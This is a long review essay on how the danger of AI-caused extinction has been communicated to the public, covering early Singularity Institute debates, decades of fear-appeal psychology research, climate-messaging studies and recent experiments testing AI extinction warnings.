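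The Institute's growing caution about AI mostly reflected a change of belief, not a change in how it presented its views. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had once assumed a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right thing to do by itself, and that he had been badly wrong. So there is no reason to think the Institute's early cheerfulness hid a private fear. But anyone who had joined to speed up AI development now belonged to an organisation that increasingly wanted developers to wait until they knew how to make AI safe.

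The Singularity Institute's *The SIAI Voice* (2004) announced that Michael Anissimov, a volunteer for two years, had become Advocacy Director and would speak at conferences and write for a wider audience. By about 2010, some supporters were saying that "Singularity" had become too closely tied to utopian storytelling to describe the Institute's work, and that no academic would take a charity with the word in its name seriously. The Institute kept the name until 2013.

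### Who needed to hear the warning?

Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin, shared the Institute's view that AI could be dangerous. He wanted governments to regulate it and thought this would take a mass movement like those for the environment and consumer safety. The Institute hoped a small team would solve the problem, so public opinion mattered much less to its plan than to his.

In his *SIAI critique*, posted to SL4 in 2003, Hibbard accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the general public. One subscriber, Samantha, more or less confirmed this of herself when she told him that most Americans believed in demons, couldn't find Iraq on a map and barely understood simple algebra, and that his faith in them was "touching". She was one person on an open list, but somebody who thinks this way will put little effort into informing the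 public, and the public can read her reasons in the archive.

In May 2006 the Institute helped organise the first Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford. Hibbard (2006) complained in *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* that nobody on the programme would argue for regulating intelligent machines. Kurzweil supported rules for biotechnology and nanotechnology but thought that a greater intelligence would always get around a lesser one. Yudkowsky, according to Hibbard, had only contempt for regulation and apparently meant to build a friendly AI that would take over before governments could react. The environmentalist Bill McKibben wanted to ban the new technologies completely. Hibbard thought Nick Bostrom might support regulation but could find nothing by him in favour of regulating AI. He couldn't understand why the organisers hadn't invited James Hughes, whom he considered the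 obvious person to make the case.

The organisers weren't hiding the danger, and they can't have been trying to keep critics away, since McKibben was on the programme. But a middle position was missing, which made the choice look starker than it was, much as the title *One World or None* had in 1946. Hibbard had his own stake in this, having sent the Institute a draft regulation three years earlier. After he complained, a correspondent suggested that he submit questions to the Summit, and he did.

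Four years later Hibbard was more worried about reassurance. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the leading American society of AI researchers, had set up a panel on the field's long-term future. Its interim report of August 2009 suggested telling people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010) grouped this advice with Kurzweil's promise that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us", and with a newspaper article in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called technology "essentially a form of service".

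Hibbard agreed with the people he was criticising that frightening AI films were mostly unrealistic, and that people might not have to fear losing control of machines. But he pointed out that the machines might serve only some people. They could cause mass unemployment, invade people's privacy and give dictators armies that nobody could defeat. If the rich could buy bigger brains and use them to get richer, everyone else would be stuck where they were, perhaps with fewer legal rights. An audience told not to worry about robot rebellion might conclude that AI posed no danger.

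If the panel's members believed that radical outcomes were unlikely, they were entitled to tell the public so, and doing so was as candid as Yudkowsky saying the opposite. But the sentence Hibbard quoted is vague, since "low" could mean one in ten or one in a million, and it gives no period of time. An equally vague warning would deserve the same complaint. The sentence also describes a plan to spread a conclusion, and people need the reasons for a conclusion to judge it for themselves.

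Hibbard argued that minds have a physical basis and that technology can do anything physically possible, so machines much smarter than people would probably exist within the lifetime of children already born. Even if both premises are true, they don't establish when such machines would exist. But he also made a striking prediction, that statistical learning from huge amounts of text would eventually lead to machines that could beat you in an argument about whether they understood language. Lanier had dismissed such methods as "only statistics and correlations".

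### The 2010 dispute on LessWrong

In August 2010 a graduate student in pure mathematics, posting as multifoliaterose, accused the Institute of making its own cause less popular. The student argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) that a speaker without credibility does more harm than no speaker at all. Listeners who find one of the speaker's claims ridiculous think worse of him, and then of everything he supports. If he is known for warning about existential risk, they become less willing to think about it. Others who have never heard him may then avoid the subject too, for fear of being associated with him.

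The author's main example was Yudkowsky's answer about what would happen if a meteorite hit him. He named a colleague who would take over "responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety", and another whose job would be to recognise a second Yudkowsky if one turned up. People could easily hear this as a claim that his work mattered more than almost anyone else's. The author thought that nobody could check such a claim, even if it was true, and that people are quick to suspect a stranger who seems to be claiming high status.

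The author concluded that Yudkowsky had increased existential risk by making such claims, and that donations to the Institute probably did more harm than good. The author argued that donors should withhold their money until the Institute required its staff to be more careful, but acknowledged that Carl Shulman, another participant in these debates, thought the Institute's overall effect was positive.

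Many commenters agreed, and one newcomer called the post an understatement. The newcomer was more disturbed that a contributor called Roko had recently left the site after a row over a post that Yudkowsky had deleted, and thought a stranger reading about it could reasonably conclude that there was "some loony cult thing going on here". Commenters then applied published cult checklists to LessWrong and reached opposite conclusions. Someone else doubted that most people at that month's Singularity Summit had even heard about the deleted post.

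The Institute's defenders had different ideas about whom it needed. Michael Vassar, its president, apparently thought people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be much use, though the author admitted possibly misunderstanding him. One commenter wanted a few really good allies instead of a lot of people who think "oh, cool" and do nothing. Another pointed out that someone who thinks you are mad gives no less money than someone who has never heard of you, so a fundraiser might benefit from provoking strong reactions, both good and bad. Others answered that officials, investors and bright students choosing careers could matter a great deal.

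The fundraising argument works for donations but doesn't answer the author's main point, that the damage spreads from the speaker to the subject. The Institute loses no money by offending a mathematician who wouldn't have donated anyway. But if the mathematician then refuses to listen to the next person who raises existential risk, that person is worse off. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often this happens and how much a committed recruit is worth, and neither side had figures for either.

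The author cited the reactions of smart people met in graduate school. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky didn't find his claims credible. Several commenters reported the opposite experience. One had read his essays on rationality, decided that he clearly knew how to think, and so became willing to listen to his stranger claims. The author replied that the charge was only about the average effect. LessWrong was a bad place to measure this average, because people Yudkowsky had won over were much more likely to be there than people he had repelled. The graduate students may have been just as unrepresentative in the other direction.

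Another defender thought that toning things down would backfire. This commenter used to wince when Yudkowsky got an awkward question in an online debate, expecting him to waffle, but found that he answered frankly and sounded reasonable. The commenter would have found an evasive answer disappointing and a little sickening. Yudkowsky was delighted that someone had noticed. His frankness foreshadowed MIRI's much blunter public statements of the 2020s. This defence doesn't really answer the post, though, because a speaker can be honest about the danger from AI when asked without bringing up his own importance to the planet's survival.

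In February 2014 the author added a note saying that the post had relied on "a somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the Institute. The author wrote that the concerns had been legitimate but less important than they seemed at the time, and that the criticisms did not apply to MIRI as it was in 2014. This retraction covered only the one organisation. The author did not withdraw the idea that an unconvincing speaker can damage a good cause, which nobody in the discussion had tested.

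The next round of publicity brought more advice to start with something milder. After American public radio covered the Institute in early 2011, commenters in the LessWrong thread *npr show all things considered on the singularity and siai* winced at a clip in which Yudkowsky spoke of an "intergalactic civilization". One, who feared that talk of the end of the world would make listeners imagine tinfoil hats, proposed getting the public to think about more obvious threats first, such as mass unemployment, and expected that people who learned enough would "stumble upon the right evidence". Another suggestion was to present the Institute's work as protection against dangerous technologies, alongside efforts against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both proposals resemble Sandberg's method, but they gradually introduce dangers rather than benefits. However, learning that AI may take jobs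 gives people no particular reason to look for evidence that it may kill everyone.

Other critics thought public relations was the smaller problem. One commenter on the 2010 post observed that people who study epidemics have to get their work past reviewers and funding bodies, so their arguments are better by the time they reach the public. The Institute had little contact with university scientists and had not been through this process.

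Goertzel pressed the same objection that October. He had worked with the Institute for years, but he rejected what he called its "Scary Idea", that anyone who built an advanced AI without first proving it safe would very probably end the human race. He accepted that this could happen, but he had found no careful published argument that it was likely, and he asked the Institute to write one. If he was right, a more modest tone would only have helped an unproven claim to spread. His own reasons for comfort were thin, however. He suggested only that high intelligence might tend to bring "a sense of connectedness with the universe" that would discourage an AI from crushing other minds.

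## Does frightening people change what they believe and do?

On average, frightening messages move people a little in the direction the communicator wants. Researchers still disagree about what happens when the audience has no good way to protect itself, as is true of most people who hear that humanity might go extinct. By 2010, psychologists had been testing fear appeals in experiments for more than fifty years, mostly on smoking, driving, vaccines and disease, but the people who argued about the Singularity Institute's tone that year had little evidence except the reactions of people they knew.

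### How the theory developed

Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published the first famous experiment in 1953. They gave American high school students one of three illustrated talks on dental hygiene. The most frightening showed diseased mouths and warned that infections from neglected teeth could lead to paralysis or blindness. This talk worried students the most but changed their habits the least. A week later, a net 8% of those who heard it had changed as the speaker advised, compared with 22% for the middle version and 36% for the mildest.

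Janis and Feshbach thought that very anxious people defend themselves against a message. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the reactions they described: people stop paying attention, become hostile to the communicator, or avoid the subject by forgetting it or playing it down. Janis later argued that increasing fear makes a message more persuasive up to a point, then less persuasive.

In 1965 Howard Leventhal and two colleagues urged Yale students to get a tetanus injection. A more frightening booklet made the students keener to have one but made no difference to how many went. Some students also received practical instructions, with a campus map showing the clinic and a request to plan when they would go. About 28% of them had the injection, compared with 3% of the others. Each group had only about 30 students, so the exact figures don't mean much. Leventhal later distinguished between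 trying to control a danger and trying to control one's fear of it.

Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory, published in 1975 and expanded in 1983, describes what people consider when they hear a warning. A smoker weighs how bad lung cancer is and how likely she is to get it against the pleasure of smoking. She also considers whether quitting would protect her (response efficacy) and whether she could manage to quit (self-efficacy), and sets this against the discomfort of withdrawal. Rogers thought these judgements mattered more than fear itself. A smoker could therefore believe a warning about lung cancer and still not quit, for example because she doubted that she could.

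Witte (1992), in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, combined the ideas of Janis, Leventhal and Rogers in the extended parallel process model. Worthington, in *Fear Appeals*, calls the model the most frequently used theory of fear appeals today. To explain why fear appeals sometimes fail, Witte proposed that people reject a message when it presents a threat without a usable remedy.

### One message in Witte's model

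Suppose a county health department sends this leaflet to every home:

"Radon, a radioactive gas you cannot see or smell, may be building up in your home. It causes lung cancer, and several houses near you have dangerous levels. A test kit costs $20. If your level is high, a contractor can fit a fan that removes most of the gas."

According to Witte, readers judge the threat first. Suppose a man on the tenth floor of an apartment block gets a leaflet that recommends installing a fan to remove radon. Radon comes from the ground, so he decides he is in no danger and throws the leaflet away without considering the fan.

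A homeowner with a basement is worried enough to keep reading. She decides that a fan would work and that she can afford one, so she orders the kit, a response known as danger control.

Her neighbour rents, and his landlord refuses to pay for any work. He is just as worried as she is but can't do much about the gas, so he deals with the fear instead, which is called fear control. He reminds himself that his grandmother lived over a damp cellar until she was 93, or decides that the county must be getting money from fan manufacturers. These three readers represent the three possible outcomes in Columbia University's outline of the theory, *The Extended Parallel Process Model*: no response, acceptance and rejection.

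If the county added photographs of tumours, the homeowner might order her kit sooner, but the tenant would have more fear to get rid of and might reject the leaflet more firmly. A sentence about a law that makes landlords fix high radon levels would probably help him more.

Researchers can use the model to explain almost any result afterwards, by saying that readers felt able to act if the message worked and helpless if it failed. The model makes a testable prediction only if researchers measure or control efficacy as well as threat, and many don't.

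It is also hard to tell fear control from good sense. The Americans who told interviewers in 1946 that there was no use worrying about the atomic bomb may have been defending themselves against fear. But they hadn't denied that the bomb was destructive, and people who can't affect a danger lose little by thinking about something else. The tenant's suspicion of the county is similarly ambiguous, since some warnings do come from people with something to sell.

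### What the experiments add up to

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. It compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one, a neutral one or none. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

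This is a small effect. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the more frightening message would score higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message did nothing. On a 100-point scale of concern with a standard deviation of 25, the groups would differ by about 7 points.

The messages frightened people much more than they persuaded them. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the average effect was d = 1.00 on fear and d = 0.30 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

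Some kinds of message did better than others:

| Type of message | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Includes a statement that the remedy works or that people can carry it out | 0.43 |
| Includes no such statement | 0.21 |
| Recommends doing something once, such as getting vaccinated | 0.43 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly, such as exercising | 0.21 |
| Stresses that the harm is severe and that the reader is at risk | 0.39 |
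| Stresses only that the harm is severe | 0.23 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues also found slightly larger effects in samples with more women. These comparisons are between different studies, so they don't prove that adding a sentence about efficacy would double a message's effect. Experimenters who include such a sentence may also choose easier subjects or write better messages.

The pattern Janis and Feshbach found did not hold up in general. Across 21 samples in which researchers tested at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did about as well as the moderate one (d = −0.05). The confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.24, so the extra fear could have done modest harm or modest good.

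In *There is something to fear* (2015), the University of Illinois' publicity for the findings, Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. This is true of the categories the team compared, none of which had a clearly negative average effect, but fear appeals did backfire in individual experiments. In one from 1966, smokers who saw the more frightening message were much less likely than other smokers to do what it recommended (d = −1.57). Results varied between samples by far more than chance would explain, so a communicator can't assume that a particular message will have the average effect.

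Participants in this research were also young, about 23 on average, and roughly four in five samples answered on the day they saw the message. Evidence about later behaviour is scarcer. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. It concerned tetanus vaccination, as Leventhal's experiment did, and found that adding a fear appeal to the information made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

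### Does fear work without a remedy?

Two years before the large meta-analysis, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from far fewer studies. They included only the six experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured what people did. A stronger threat changed behaviour when efficacy was high (d = 0.31) but had no detectable effect when it was low. Efficacy likewise mattered only when the threat was high (d = 0.71). They concluded that health campaigners should use frightening messages only after pilot studies have shown that the campaign makes people feel able to act.

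*Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six meta-analyses, concluded that telling people how to cope, and especially that they can cope, does more to promote protective action than telling them about the threat.

The two meta-analyses disagree partly because they measured different things. For most of the 248 samples in the larger one, researchers recorded only attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. The two also defined low efficacy differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues noted whether a message included a statement about efficacy. But people already know that they can brush their teeth or wear a seat belt, so many who saw no such statement must have felt capable anyway. Their average of 0.21 therefore doesn't show how fear affects people who feel helpless. The experiments that Peters and colleagues selected come closer to showing this, but six studies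 can easily miss a small effect, so "no detectable effect" might mean a slight benefit or a slight harm.

Large individual experiments don't settle the matter either. In an experiment on anti-smoking messages that Wong and Cappella published in 2009, a stronger threat had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (d = −0.01, 277 people) but a large effect when efficacy was high (d = 0.81, 278 people), almost exactly as Peters and colleagues would predict. But in a 1966 experiment by Godwin Chu on a treatment for roundworm in Taiwan, a stronger threat worked even in the low-efficacy group (d = 0.36), though much less than in the high-efficacy group (d = 1.71).

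Everyone in this dispute agrees that a frightening message works better with a credible remedy. They disagree about whether a frightening message without a remedy does a little good, nothing or some harm. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)* warns that health messages can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce a risk, and this has become common advice. The evidence for a general backfire effect is weak, but there is still a strong case for including a remedy because people can't act on a warning if they don't know what to do.

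### Climate change

Climate change is the best-studied threat that is both very large and, for many people, distant. Only 13 of the 248 samples in the large meta-analysis concerned the environment or society. Their average effect was d = 0.24, close to that of the health messages, but with a wide confidence interval (0.02 to 0.45).

The best-known evidence against alarming climate messages comes from two small experiments that Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published in 2011. In the first, fewer than 100 students read one of two articles about global warming. Both articles began with the same scientific evidence, but one ended with coming devastation and the other with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just, so that people get what they deserve, became more sceptical of global warming after reading the article that ended with devastation. Feinberg and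 Willer argued that a catastrophe which kills innocent people contradicts belief in a just world, and that people find it easier to doubt the catastrophe than to give up the belief.

In 2009, Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported that frightening images got people's attention and made climate change seem important, but also left them feeling that they could do nothing about it. Witte had warned about this combination. Pictures of practical steps, such as cycling, made people feel more capable but did less to make the problem seem important. The studies, conducted in Britain, used interviews, group discussions and exercises with pictures, and recorded how people reacted to the images but not what they did afterwards.

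*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), whose many authors include Willer, reports a much bigger test. The researchers randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 exercises or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One exercise used "doom and gloom" messages to arouse negative emotions. Participants then answered questions about climate change and policy, and said whether they would share a post about how eating less meat and dairy reduces emissions. Finally, they could have up to eight real trees planted, one for each page of numbers they searched for particular combinations.

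The gloomy messages raised willingness to share the post by 12.1%, more than any other exercise. None of the 11 exercises increased tree planting, and the gloomy messages reduced it. They also lowered support for climate policies among people who were already doubtful about climate change, even though they made some of them more willing to share the post.

The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so the reduction does not show that fear paralysed the participants. People who had already spent several minutes on an exercise may just have run out of patience for a tedious task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some exercises still reduced planting and five others now increased it, but the gloomy messages were not among those five. The researchers also suggested that reminders of disaster may have made planting a few trees seem pointless, but they did not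 test this directly.

The trial also only partly supports Feinberg and Willer. Doubters showed the same kind of resistance, but in their support for policy. None of the exercises clearly reduced average belief in climate change, and the researchers didn't test whether people who believed in a just world reacted differently.

In a related experiment, behavioural scientists and members of the public predicted the American results. The scientists predicted changes in belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group predicted the effects on tree planting better than a simple rule that nothing would work. Confident advice about which messages get people to act deserves some suspicion, even when it comes from experts.

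An extremely alarming message can also make people feel less threatened. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* (2026), a systematic review, found that describing environmental problems as dangers to health usually made people feel more threatened. But in one study of biodiversity loss, a more catastrophic message made people feel less threatened than a milder one containing the same facts.

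The quality of the argument matters too. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* describes an experiment on global warming and environmentally friendly shopping, in which strong arguments worked better than weak ones only among people who were moderately afraid. Fear may have led them to examine the arguments more closely. If so, arousing some fear helps communicators more when they have good evidence.

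### Hopeful messages

Feinberg and Willer's second ending, which offered possible solutions, did not make believers in a just world more sceptical. Many communicators have since concluded that hope works better than fear. Later evidence is more mixed, partly because researchers have used "hope" to describe quite different messages.

In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding tested how people reacted to news that growth in global carbon emissions had stalled. An optimistic account of this made people more hopeful, but it also made climate change seem less of a risk, which weakened their motivation to act. The message was closer to reassuring than hopeful, because its point was that things were already improving.

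Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*. They assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or a control group. Some participants imagined a bad future that could result from failing to deal with climate change, and others imagined a good future that could result from acting. In both cases, some pictured themselves in that future and others pictured a fictional character.

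Imagining oneself in the bad future raised intentions to act more than any other exercise. It also made people angrier and more afraid, and the risk seemed greater to them. Imagining the good future did not reliably raise intentions, whether people pictured themselves or someone else. The participants were all adults in one country and reported only their plans, so they might have been no more willing to plant trees than the people in the 63-country trial. But the result makes it hard to argue that fear generally demotivates people or that picturing a good outcome is enough.

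People could still prevent the bad future in the exercise. An unavoidable disaster might have had a very different effect.

The exercise closest to a hopeful framing asked participants to write a letter that a child close to them would read years later, describing their efforts to leave a habitable planet. Sinclair and colleagues found that the letter ranked second for intentions to act and made people feel angry, hopeful and determined. In the 63-country trial, a similar letter produced the largest increase in support for climate policies, 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, and raised support among nearly everyone except the most extreme doubters. But it also reduced tree planting. The letter may have been effective for reasons other than hope, because participants also spent several minutes thinking about a child they loved.

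The 2025 experiment also complicates the theory. Quizzes and information about how much good various actions would do made people rate the actions as more effective, but didn't make them intend to do more. Imagining themselves in the bad future did raise people's intentions, even though it didn't make the actions seem more effective. So telling people that a remedy works may not be enough to motivate them, and they may be willing to act without being further convinced that it works.

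### How far the findings apply to human extinction

A typical health message warns you about a danger to yourself and recommends something that protects you. A radon fan, for example, works whether or not the neighbours install one. Someone worried about extinction can write to a legislator, give money or join a campaign, but these won't protect her unless a great many other people act too.

The research suggests telling people that the recommended action works, but an honest communicator often has to say that one letter will almost certainly change nothing. The communicator could argue that the stakes make up for the odds, since a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing eight billion deaths would save 800 lives on average. That may persuade readers who are used to such calculations, but nobody in the health experiments needed one to feel that quitting smoking was worthwhile. It is more natural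 to tell people what a campaign could achieve if many joined, provided there is good reason to believe it. Overstating the chance of success might make the message more effective, but would also mislead people.

Fear appeals have worked better for behaviours that take one decision, such as getting vaccinated. Signing a petition or making a donation to prevent extinction also takes only one decision. Changing careers is much more demanding, and an average effect of 0.29 is little help in predicting how many people a message will persuade to do it.

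Fredric Powell's experiment on fallout shelters, published in 1965, is probably the closest thing to an extinction warning in the large meta-analysis. Frightening men about the danger to their families seemed to persuade them (d = 0.84), frightening them about the danger to themselves seemed to have the opposite effect (d = −0.52), and frightening them about the danger to the nation had almost no effect (d = 0.01). Each comparison included fewer than 30 men, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people care more about a danger to their children than to their country, though the idea is plausible.

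People also have no experience of extinction to learn from. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* discusses a theory by Roy Baumeister and colleagues that one of the main uses of fear is to teach lessons for next time. A driver who nearly crashes while overtaking on a bend is frightened, thinks about what went wrong, and learns not to do it again. Smokers who haven't had lung cancer have probably known someone who did. Nobody has lived through a near-extinction caused by AI or an engineered plague, so a warning about either can't draw on a memory like the driver's.

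Unfamiliarity might make a frightening message more persuasive. In an experiment that Reginald Smart and Dianne Fejer published in 1974, frightening messages about marijuana had almost no effect on students' intentions, whether or not they had used the drug. A frightening message about a made-up drug had a very large effect (d = 1.66). The students had opinions about marijuana, but they knew nothing about the made-up drug except what the experimenters told them. The public is in a similar position when experts describe a danger from a new technology. So if a warning or a reassurance persuades people, that is not evidence that it is true.

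Experts agree on the danger described in most health messages, so researchers can reasonably treat a smoker's doubts about lung cancer as defensive. But experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction, so someone who rejects that warning may be avoiding fear, or may have read the arguments and found them weak. A communicator who assumes the listener is avoiding fear will keep adjusting the message's tone, even if the listener wants better evidence.

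The findings on levels of fear also raise doubt about whether to mention extinction at all. If a moderately frightening message persuades people as well as a very frightening one, moving from "this could kill millions" to "this could kill everyone" may gain little support, especially if Derek Parfit was right that most people don't see extinction as a uniquely bad outcome. This argument extrapolates from studies of topics like drugs and dangerous driving, and researchers have now tested messages about AI extinction directly. Persuasiveness is also only one reason to mention extinction. A speaker who thinks extinction is the main danger has to consider what the audience will believe if nobody tells them about it.

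## What have experiments with messages about AI extinction found?

Since 2023, researchers have tested warnings about AI and extinction on members of the public, a lecture audience and AI experts. Perceived risk rose somewhat on average in most of the studies that measured it, but many participants didn't change their minds. Researchers have mostly asked for opinions, so they have learned much less about what people do afterwards.

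### Do people come to think extinction is more likely?

One early test used publicly available online news coverage. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, Alexia Georgiadis asked 500 American and Dutch adults in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century, both before and after they read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fears. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did.

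Georgiadis had no control group, and participants who saw the same question again right after a warning could guess which answer the researcher hoped for. Georgiadis also asked participants to list events that might cause extinction, and counted a success whenever AI appeared for the first time or moved up the list. By this measure, the articles and videos worked on 40% of people. But she grouped people who moved AI down the list with those who hadn't changed their minds, so random changes could raise the success count but not lower it. The average estimate doesn't have this problem.

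When the Existential Risk Observatory asked people for the three most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years, more than 90% didn't mention AI, robots or anything similar, so estimates had plenty of room to rise.

The audience at the Harvard talk in March 2026 was already worried, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that its mean estimate of the risk rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the talk's effect. People chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, so a few people changing their answers could move the median by 20 points. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the answers of 89. Of those, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down. One of the two researchers, Nate Soares of MIRI, was also the speaker.

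People new to the argument changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about it raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. The groups are very small, but the pattern resembles the 1974 experiment in which students were much easier to frighten about a made-up drug than about marijuana.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether warnings about AI would change the minds of people who work on it. Field e-mailed 1,090 of them, most of whom had published machine learning papers, and 111 replied. Each rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", then read one of four short texts and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, including an extract from an essay by Bill Joy and a vivid scenario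 by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, the control, was an ordinary news article about preventing the misuse of AI.

The experts became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field suggests that they held firm worldviews and were reluctant to revise them. The experiment was also small, with only 87 people continuing past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Comparisons between groups of that size usually miss all but large effects.

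Some experts thought the texts were badly argued. One wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph. A more frightening text probably would not have satisfied either of them.

Field also found that experts who were less familiar with the vocabulary of AI safety tended to be less concerned, and proposed teaching them the basic concepts. But concern may lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The relationship was also weak. Familiarity with one central concept had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which means it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in experts' answers to that question.

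### Fear, hope and support for regulation

The most direct comparison of fear and hope comes from Johanna's master's dissertation at Oxford, which randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and might cause a catastrophe, either because people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful version covered only the dangers. The hopeful version also described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

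The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. The differences were clearest at the ends of the scale, which ran from 1 (extremely low risk) to 7 (extremely high). In the control group, 2% chose 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article. The share choosing 1 was a third of that in the control group. If the four groups were equal in size, the 2% and 9% represent about six and 27 people. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect on perceived risk, according to Johanna's analysis.

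Johanna then asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles increased support for it. Support was highest among people who had read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles could easily be due to chance. (The automatic summary under Johanna's post omitted this and presented the hopeful article as the clear winner.)

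Johanna found two likely reasons for the hopeful article's success. Its readers were more inclined to believe it, and they had more confidence that regulation would work. This fits the idea that warnings persuade better when people believe the remedy will work.

The fearful article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. People who felt afraid after reading were more likely to support a pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to, perhaps because reading about promising safety work made a pause seem less necessary. Campaigners who want a pause might therefore choose a different article from campaigners who want a regulator.

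The findings about emotions are less secure than the findings about articles, because Johanna randomly assigned the articles people read but not their emotions. People who were frightened by an article may have already been more worried about AI. Johanna also used only one article for each tone, so something else about the texts could explain the differences. Johanna acknowledged testing too many things without firm hypotheses and asked readers to interpret the results cautiously.

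Articles about everyday harms can also increase support for regulation. In May 2024, other researchers gave Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either the harms or the benefits of AI in areas such as health care, education and public safety. A control group read only a definition of AI. The article about harms made people's expectations of AI more negative by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. The article about benefits made expectations more positive by 0.40 points but didn't reduce support for regulation.

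The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, and the other two with 829 and 877. If the rule removed impatient people from only two of the three groups, the groups were no longer alike, and part of the difference in their results may come from who remained.

The length of a warning may also matter. In an earlier experiment, the warning was a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message. But the longer article also covered different harms, so the two experiments don't show that a longer warning about extinction would be more persuasive.

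Optimistic messages can also change opinions. In an experiment with 862 people in Germany, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) found that an article stressing progress left readers with more trust in AI than one stressing risk. The study was about AI as a source of scientific information, so it provides little evidence about messages on extinction.

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harms. The Institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026) reports that the research behind this advice included interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 American adults. The Institute wants people to understand how developers could design AI to reduce bias and serve the public. Its advice about inevitability may well apply to extinction too, since people have little reason to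 campaign against something they can't prevent. But communicators can still talk about extinction without calling it inevitable.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics often say that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords considered the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Drexler had made a similar complaint about grey goo.

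Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not in style.

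Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The extinction headlines increased AI's perceived capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. AI's perceived capability to cause present harms also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, although ratings of present harms should have fallen if the critics were right.

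The second experiment produced one contrary result, in which people who saw the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). It also did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, where the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and well within what chance could produce.

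The article's title therefore slightly overstates the finding. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, but they can't rule out a small effect. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense" of attention to present problems.

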